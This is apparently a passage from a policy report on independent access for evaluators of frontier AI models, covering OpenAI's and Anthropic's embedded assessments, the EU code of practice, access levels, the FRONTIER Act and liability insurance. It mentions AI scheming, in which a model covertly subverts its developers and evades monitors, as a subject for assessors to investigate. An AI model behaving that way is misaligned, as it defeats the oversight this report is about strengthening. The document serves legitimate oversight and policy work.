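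OpenAI has a reasonable interest in enforcing the limits of an evaluation. If every employee could decide what METR saw, the company could not protect its research or its security arrangements, and it might become less willing to invite evaluators. But OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate a serious failure. Sending METR an extra document is different from selling that document to a competitor, even if both break the same confidentiality agreement.

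The dismissals may also affect people who did nothing wrong. An employee who isn't sure whether a fact is within an assessor's scope now has a strong reason to say nothing. A list of approved contacts could give some protection, because the people on it know they may talk. It would help more if OpenAI also told them in writing which subjects they may discuss and promised not to punish honest mistakes.

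When OpenAI announced the four assessors, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to walk it back quietly. He has a personal grievance against OpenAI, but he knows from experience what evaluators asked for, and Transluce's published terms support his point about access.

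### The right to describe one's own limits

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency", and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

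This matters most when an assessor finds nothing wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden problem. Let p be that initial probability and d the chance that the assessor would find the problem if it existed. If the assessor never raises a false alarm, the probability that the problem exists despite a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

An assessor with deep access might find a problem 90% of the time when there is one, and a clean report would then reduce the probability of a problem from 30% to about 4%. An assessor with narrow access might find it only 20% of the time, and a clean report would reduce the probability only to about 26%. Both reports could use the same words, "we found no evidence of a problem". Without a description of the access, a reader might mistake the narrow assessment for the deep one and give the developer far more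 credit than it had earned.

Meta-transparency prevents that mistake. It also discourages refusals, because the developer has to expect them to appear in the final report. METR used a right of this kind at Anthropic when it listed the types of evidence it had seen but could not describe.

But it does not help the assessor find the problem. In the example, the reader learns that the right figure is 26%, and only better access could lower it to 4%. Assessors also can't report being denied a document they didn't know existed. The limits on Slack and on conversations with staff matter so much because those are where an outsider would learn what to ask for.

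The right also depends on the assessor's willingness to use it. Transluce intends to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the details are not final. A group seeking more access has a reason to describe the limits on its current access politely. Even if an assessor said publicly that OpenAI had given too little access, OpenAI would not be obliged to give more.

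### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

Apollo's assignment was to investigate scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

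*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". It also reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

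The announced assignment was much broader than the one Meinke described. Apollo was to assess four claims, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Could one part of one model's training be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | What the model was rewarded for throughout its training | Only for that part |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | Access to the model and the results of earlier tests | No, unless Apollo could also run tests |
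| Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside OpenAI | Records of that use | No |
| Monitors would notice the reasoning behind subversion | Examples of reasoning and the monitoring systems | Partly at best |

If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not properly assess most of what OpenAI announced. Nightingale likewise called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" in a memo that Faisal quotes.

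OpenAI's best defence is that this was only the start. In its November announcement, it divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised access to "selected" models and records in the first. Apollo referred to "scoped rules of access" in its own announcement, and Chen's word "initial" is also consistent with this defence. A company might reasonably begin with a small part of its systems, check that the arrangement is secure, and then expand it. But the first-stage list included monitoring systems and flagged behaviours as well as training records, so one part of one model's training would be a narrow start even to that stage.

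The dispute was still unresolved on 5 December. The wording of the agreement, and of OpenAI's messages to Apollo about scope, would show which side is closer to the truth. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms it was accepting fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In December it complained that it was getting less than those terms.

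Chen also objected to the timing. Apollo has the right to describe its limits, but OpenAI evidently did not welcome hearing about them in public during negotiations. Waiting for the final report would have been more courteous to OpenAI, but the complaint would then have come too late to widen this pilot. If the four months are already running, even a three-week argument about scope would use up about a sixth of them.

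OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair reason for a modest first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company had worked out what it was willing to give. The consequences also go beyond the pilot because, as Faisal points out, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that outside groups like Apollo can do the work.

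### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic quickly found a partner for its own pledge. Constantin reported that Anthropic said in mid-September it would embed evaluators from the consulting company Accenture and pay them at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main problem.

Accenture's independence may be a problem because it is also a major customer of Anthropic, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty, the London firm leading the evaluation work, has belonged to Accenture since January. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in the same announcement, writing that the money should come from pooled or government sources but that neither yet existed. Transluce's unpaid arrangement avoids this conflict, but a small nonprofit can't work unpaid at every developer indefinitely.

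METR's study of research speed is better evidence of what access at Anthropic is like in practice, but METR began it a month before Altman's pledge and did not have the full access of an employee.

Anthropic's chief executive has reported that work with embedded evaluators is under way. Anthropic therefore has a partner and a budget and has begun the work, but outsiders still know little about what the evaluators can see. To judge whether the evaluators have access like that of employees, outsiders would need terms as specific as the ones Transluce published, including which records Accenture's staff can open, who decides on their requests and what they can publish if Anthropic objects.

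## Minimum access written in advance: the EU code of practice and proposed access levels

OpenAI and Anthropic promised outsiders deep access and worked out the terms later. An access floor is a minimum level of access that a developer commits to before anyone knows what the next model can do. The nearest existing example is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires outside evaluation before and after a model's release.

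The code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

### Outside evaluation before a release

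A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. The assessment covers four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation) and any others the company identifies. For each danger, both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The company has to repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

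The evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and resources:

- **Access.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators may need the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, as well as relevant training data and earlier test results.
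- **Time.** At least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

The code gives a number only for time, and only as an example. Its glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". A company that offers black-box access and an evaluator who wants access to the model's activations could therefore both claim that the code supports their position.

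Evaluators must have expertise in the danger they are testing for, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need access to. In return, the developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's responses without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

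The code requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators only if they plan to put the model on the market. During development, they have to run only lighter tests, which don't have to involve outsiders. If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to sell at all, the code's minimum access no longer applies. It probably still applies to a restricted release, because selling a model only to approved customers still puts it on the market.

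### Free access after a release

Once a model is on sale, the signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it sells, that version's reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's public Fable models, for example, redirect requests to build exploits, so an ordinary customer can't measure how well the models build them. An evaluator admitted under this rule could test a version without such filters.

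The developer can provide access over the internet, at its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish criteria for assessing applications, but for the version without safeguards it can set stricter criteria and admit fewer people. A critic whose application fails can compare it with the published criteria, but the code provides no appeal.

The developer may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

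- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- misuse users' confidential data
- knowingly endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

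The terms made public so far for OpenAI's embedded assessors set no comparable limit on redactions or delays. But the code's protection from retaliation and its publication deadline apply only to access after release, not to testing before release. The ban on retaliation would plainly cover a lawsuit or a blocked account, but it is less clear that it would cover a developer's decision not to invite an inconvenient evaluator to test the next model.

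### Models judged "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can skip both kinds of outside evaluation if it judges a new model to be "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing "safe reference model". It makes this judgement itself, separately for each risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must know the model well, and is presumed to if it built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

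The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

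The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty.

An exemption like this makes sense because qualified evaluators are scarce, and a smaller, cheaper version of a model they have already examined rarely needs another month of their time. Developers would also find it hard to use the exemption for a major new model. Mythos Preview, for example, was so much better at building exploits than Opus 4.6 that no one could honestly have called the two similar.

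When improvements are smaller, whether a developer reports an increase can depend on which benchmarks it uses. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles but clearly better on simulated networks. If OpenAI had compared the two models only on the puzzles, it could have reported no increase. The code requires the benchmarks to be relevant and state-of-the-art, but the developer picks and runs them.

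The reference model can be a weak point too. A company can use a model it sold in June 2025 as the reference even if no outsider ever examined it. The code is also unclear about whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, five successive models that each score 2 points higher than the last would gain 10 points in total, though no single increase looked important.

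The exemption also means that a signatory doesn't have to publish even a summary of its report on a model it judges similarly safe. If the signatory makes that judgement for every risk it identified, it can skip the six-monthly updates too. Outsiders could lose their access to the model without learning that the developer had used the exemption, or why. Similarly, under Anthropic's policy, a finding of "below the threshold" can remove the need for an external review.

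The AI Office gets much better evidence than the developer's assurance alone. The developer must send it a report that justifies the comparison and includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test. The office can ask for more samples. National security law is the only permitted ground for redacting the report.

But the developer doesn't need the office's approval before it releases the model. The report is due by the day of release, and if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. The interim report doesn't have to contain the justification for the exemption, so customers may have been using the model for three weeks by the time an official reads it.

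The Commission would have to use its powers under the AI Act, which now include fines, to reject the developer's judgement. An outside researcher who disagrees can write to the office but has no formal right to challenge the decision. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the evaluations it skipped.

A second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must justify the exemption to the AI Office. It must also count the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could make its search more likely to fail by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse, so the AI Office would need to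 see the offer as well as the result of the search.

### Three aspects of access

Because "adequate" and "appropriate" are vague, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators could receive. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

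Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal activations and train it towards a goal they choose. Grey-box access lies between the two and can include fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own data) and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token.

Log-probabilities help evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can feed in that answer and calculate its probability in a single pass. This works only if the evaluator can write the answer out in advance, so it doesn't replace ordinary testing.

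Information covers the training data, the tools and settings a model will have when it is used, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. Without it, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to refuse.

Time was often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of what the code suggests. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra information is also less valuable in a short evaluation, because evaluators don't have time to read it.

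### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three access levels. Each one includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Inputs and outputs, raw reasoning, saved copies from training, a version that rarely refuses, the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Full access to activations, custom training goals, direct access to the filters |
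| **Information** | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, basic claims about internal tests, details of how well safeguards work | Detailed test methods, settings and tool configurations | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the evaluators' results |

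Level 1 counts as black-box access, but it provides far more than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum the code allows, and they think developers could already offer Level 2 without significant security risks. They match the levels to three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods beyond the state of the art. They accept that the code can be interpreted in other ways.

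The proposal recommends Level 1 for minor updates, but a developer might exempt these altogether as "similarly safe". The levels also reflect what was publicly known in January 2026, when no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals, although mostly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Deeper access has some support from outside the evaluation field. When the Commission drafted rules for its own inspections, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed access to weights and infrastructure because testing through an ordinary interface can't reveal every systemic risk.

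### What could leak, and how to prevent it

Deeper access is riskier. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and one who can see activations might recover some of its weights. Someone who studies the filters learns how to get past them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

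Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with tools that other industries already use. An evaluator can run deep tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's premises. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, confidentiality agreements can cover what people learn, and logs can show who opened which file. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, are promising but still too cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

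All of this takes the developer's staff away from other work. Standard terms would save some negotiation, and a single contact person could handle the evaluators' requests.

Security measures can also give the developer too much control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices, vetting and escorted access among the possible protections, but warns that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. A full log of a session, for example, would contain the evaluators' tests, which the code forbids a developer to store without permission. The developer could instead log who connected and what left the building, and let the evaluators keep their prompts and results private.

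### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators had written their own minimum conditions a year before OpenAI's pilot assessments were due to begin in earnest. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dated 4 December 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page, is a standard and checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers and helped to write AEF-1, has described how it applies the main conditions:

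- **Access.** It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding.
- **Control.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- **Openness.** It publishes its results, the tests it ran, the versions it had and how long it had them.
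- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but developers can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. It also indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The EU code puts duties on developers that sign it, while AEF-1 lists the terms evaluators should insist on. Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's main requirement as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording fits any kind of test, but the evaluator has to argue for each item of access. If the developer still refuses, the evaluator can turn the work down or publish a report that describes the gap, but the model goes on sale in either case.

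### An invented example

Suppose a developer has decided that a model crosses its cyber threshold if it can build working exploits for 20% of the flaws in a test set. The developer announces that its new model managed 36%, says the model has crossed the threshold, and gives it to 30 approved companies. A university team that had ordinary accounts for earlier models wants to check the 36% figure.

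**With no floor**, the team has only the announcement. It can study older models and guess.

**With a fixed floor**, the developer has promised qualified evaluators a standard account for every new model, with the usual safety filters. The team keeps its remote access, but the filters send 80% of its exploit requests to a weaker model. If the new model succeeds in 14% of single attempts and the weaker one in 2%, the team will measure

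0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.4%.

The filters have cut the team's result to less than a third of the new model's success rate in single attempts. Because the team can't separate the filters' effect from the model's ability, it might wrongly conclude that the developer had greatly exaggerated the danger. The team can still use the account to study the model's honesty or political bias.

**If the minimum access increases with the model's danger**, the developer's declaration that the model is dangerous entitles the team to deeper access in a safer place. The team members pass a background check and spend 20 business days at the developer's offices, using a version of the model without filters on a computer with no internet connection. They succeed in 14% of 400 attempts, with a 95% interval of about 11–17%, which is entirely below the threshold.

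The team can also read the developer's test methods, which show that the developer gave the model three attempts at each flaw and counted any success. If every attempt has an independent 14% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%.

Neither side made a mistake. They disagree about whether the threshold should allow for repeated attempts. The developer has a good argument that it should, because attackers can also try again, but the developer ought to have published that rule beforehand. Without the visit, nobody outside the developer would have known to ask about it.

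| | No floor | Fixed floor | Rising floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version tested** | None | With filters | Without filters |
| **Place** | None | The team's own office | The developer's office |
| **Success per attempt** | Unknown | 4.4% | 14% |
| **The developer's methods** | Only what it publishes | Only what it publishes | Full test methods |
| **Can the team contest the finding?** | Hardly | Not reliably | Yes |

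The rising floor is less convenient for the team, which must travel, work without some of its usual software and leave behind any member who fails the background check. Removing the standard account in exchange would be a mistake, because most research doesn't need the dangerous version. The promise would also need a deadline for vetting, or the developer could technically keep it while the team waited for months.

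### Models too dangerous to share

A developer that commits in advance to a minimum level of access might have to share a model that turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. The first weeks after discovering such a danger may be the worst time to give more people access.

Supervised access addresses much of this concern, since evaluators can test a model without possessing it. Under the code, evaluators may already test on the developer's premises, and developers are to take security into account when they grant deeper access. OpenAI shared Astra, a model at the highest danger level, with the EU's cybersecurity agency, so even such a model need not be off limits to every outsider.

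However, a secure room can't stop people from remembering what they read. This matters little for a software exploit that will soon be patched, but a workable recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous. For tests that might reveal one, a developer could reasonably insist on specialists who already handle hazardous knowledge, even if that excludes most applicants. It could also let them score answers without taking any text away.

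Minimum access rules could also let a developer suspend evaluators' access briefly in an emergency, perhaps for ten business days, as long as it gives its reasons in writing and access resumes automatically. Without an end date, the developer could again exclude evaluators whenever it declared a model dangerous.

A developer's promise cannot bind a government. The US order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would have overridden a guarantee of minimum access, at least for foreign evaluators.

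### When the minimum becomes the norm

Companies often treat a minimum as a target. If the code suggests 20 business days, a developer might refuse to give 30, and an evaluator who asks for more than 20 may look unreasonable. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

But many evaluators were getting far less. Even a rigid limit of 20 days would have quadrupled the time for those who had a week with a Claude model. Some developers have since gone further without being required to. METR studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, and OpenAI has agreed to a four-month project with Apollo, though the two disagree about how much Apollo can see.

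The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, prefers to let developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep an assessment should go, depending on the model and its risks. This flexibility avoids spending scarce expertise on models that don't need it, but it gives the choice back to the company whose claims are in question. A required minimum level of access would still allow flexibility above that level.

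Linking minimum access to how dangerous a model is would also make a low standard less likely to become permanent. Under a scheme based on the three access levels, a major jump in ability would move evaluators from Level 1 to Level 2 or 3. But the developer would still decide whether such a jump had happened, and might be slower to admit one if doing so let more outsiders in. A public trigger that is harder to dispute, such as the amount of computing power used in training, could set a basic level of access for every large model.

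### Who counts as an evaluator

Minimum access does little for independent scrutiny if the developer can reserve it for friendly evaluators. The code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free of its control. It doesn't specify how much income from a developer counts as dependence. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts what standards of independence and competence evaluators should meet.

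The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asks more specifically that evaluators not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation, would struggle to meet the condition on other business because it is also a major Anthropic customer. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, who should be able to report where they disagree.

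Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complained that many of the Forum's twelve organisations share funders and personnel with one another and with the AI industry. Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, since few people outside the industry know how to test a frontier model. But evaluators with similar backgrounds can miss the same problems, so a developer that picked three of them might get less variety than three evaluators would normally provide.

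Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then argued that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team created a conflict of this kind. METR dealt with it openly, but a minimum standard should not depend on the evaluator's goodwill.

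His most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. An evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, even if nobody mentions the next invitation. A minimum access requirement could reduce this pressure better than a conflict-of-interest rule can. If every evaluator who meets published criteria is entitled to test the next model, an evaluator who writes a harsh report is less likely to lose access. For this to work, the entitlement must carry over from one model to the next, and someone other than the developer should decide who qualifies.

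The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, partly because companies still choose the outsiders who assess them. Such a body would need protection from industry influence, and accreditation could exclude small groups and newcomers if it required a long record of testing restricted models. To avoid this, the body could let newcomers qualify by first testing older or openly available models.

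## Proposals to give the decision to someone else

A guaranteed minimum level of access helps evaluators challenge a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but the developer can still ignore them. External adjudication would let another body make the decision or overrule it. The US and the EU already do part of this. The NSA decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk. Proposals to go further differ on who would decide, what evidence they would have and where a developer could appeal.

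### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the one before:

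| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

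Developers would apply these definitions to themselves. A large developer that failed to register could be fined $10,000 a day, but the bill has no procedure for designating a model that falls below the thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

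LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The developer still makes the determination

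Under the bill, the amount of computing power would determine only whether the law applies. Each large developer would still choose its own capability thresholds, assess whether a model crosses them, and decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these could limit developers' freedom a great deal or hardly at all.

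Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this leaves the decision to release dangerous models to companies with a strong incentive to release them. It gave the bill credit for letting the government halt a release afterwards.

The bill normally requires a developer to publish its safety report by the day it releases a model. But if the developer gives the model only to customers who are bound to confidentiality for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and keep it from the public until a wider release. Under this exception, Anthropic might not have had to publish its long system card for Mythos Preview. The bill already lets developers redact anything that would endanger public safety, so it is hard to see why they also need permission to withhold the whole report.

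### How licensed verifiers would work

The bill's verifiers are called independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the basic version. The government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private bodies to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies that volunteer for certification get a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

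Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because this approach keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date.

The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for very large developers. It would work like this:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that sets out its tests and how it will keep them current. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
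2. A developer hires it. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and can impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must describe any material limits on its access.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
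5. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI's embedded assessors accepted. For example, a company that denied a verifier access to its staff could be fined up to $1 million a day. The verifier would also examine models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange question for a technical body, because two verifiers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about how many cured diseases would justify a given chance of disaster.

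A verifier also could not reverse the developer's decision. Its strongest power would be to alert the Secretary of Commerce, which it must do within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would rule within 30 days on whether the developer had cut too much from the public report, but only if certain federal and state officials requested it. A verifier in METR's position at Anthropic would have no formal right to request a ruling.

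Under the bill, researchers who are not auditors or verifiers would get no access. The bill would also bar states from making new rules on outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, including rules that require developers to give evaluators access to a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among the laws this clause is aimed at.

### Choosing a lenient verifier

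The main objection to licensed verifiers is that the developer picks and pays them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026) compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities could choose which agency rated those securities, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

Developers could benefit from this choice even if every verifier were honest. Suppose there are five verifiers and a model that deserves to fail. Each verifier makes mistakes independently and has a 20% chance of passing it. A developer that could learn each one's likely verdict before hiring would find at least one favourable verifier with a probability of

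1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can't hide a bad report, because the Under Secretary gets it on the same day and can order another assessment to check it. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But a developer could still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one would risk its licence and reputation but little of its money.

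Weil doubts that the threat of losing a licence is enough to keep verifiers strict. He argues that if the government had the expertise to catch lenient verifiers, there would be much less reason to hire private ones. This goes a little too far, since an agency needs fewer experts to recheck one assessment in ten than to carry out all ten. The agency could also assign verifiers itself, so that developers could not pick lenient ones.

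Several states have considered milder versions. Weil reports that a failed California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia is studying the idea.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, set a premium, and provide cover only if the developer fixed problems. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the resulting harm, and one that charged too much would lose the developer to a competitor. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which takes no expertise in AI.

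His historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down.

The biggest weakness, which Weil acknowledges, is that insurers can't pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. The premium would therefore reflect about a hundredth of the expected harm, and would leave out the kind of harm that capability thresholds exist to prevent.

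Weil wants public oversight for those risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Trout (2024) proposed a government programme that would charge developers above a compute threshold a compulsory, risk-based fee for each training run. That would make money available for larger losses, but government officials would again have to judge how dangerous each run was.

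Pricing the insurance is also difficult because insurers have no records of past AI catastrophes. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had comparable records, and that they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Policies would cover a company's whole operations for a year, with a new assessment after a major change.

Insurers might also refuse to cover frontier models. If they all did, compulsory insurance would in effect ban the models without a legislature having voted to do so. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares AI with oil shipping, where nearly all major ports require insurance. Tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get it, and Iran's exports collapsed.

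Insurance has another drawback in disputes over restricted access. An insurer loses money when it wrongly accepts that a model is safe, but much less when a developer wrongly declares one dangerous, because people without access can't cause claims. The insurer would also have little reason to help a university check the developer's declaration. Licensed verifiers have a similar bias, since the bill lets the government punish them for approving unsafe models but not for endorsing needless secrecy.

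### What the industry accepts

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, favours letting outsiders assess models but not letting them make the decision. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. They can confirm the developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The paper recommends giving them only the information they need.

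The Forum has practical reasons for this position. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and two assessors' results may not be comparable without technical standards. A developer's own staff also know the model best.

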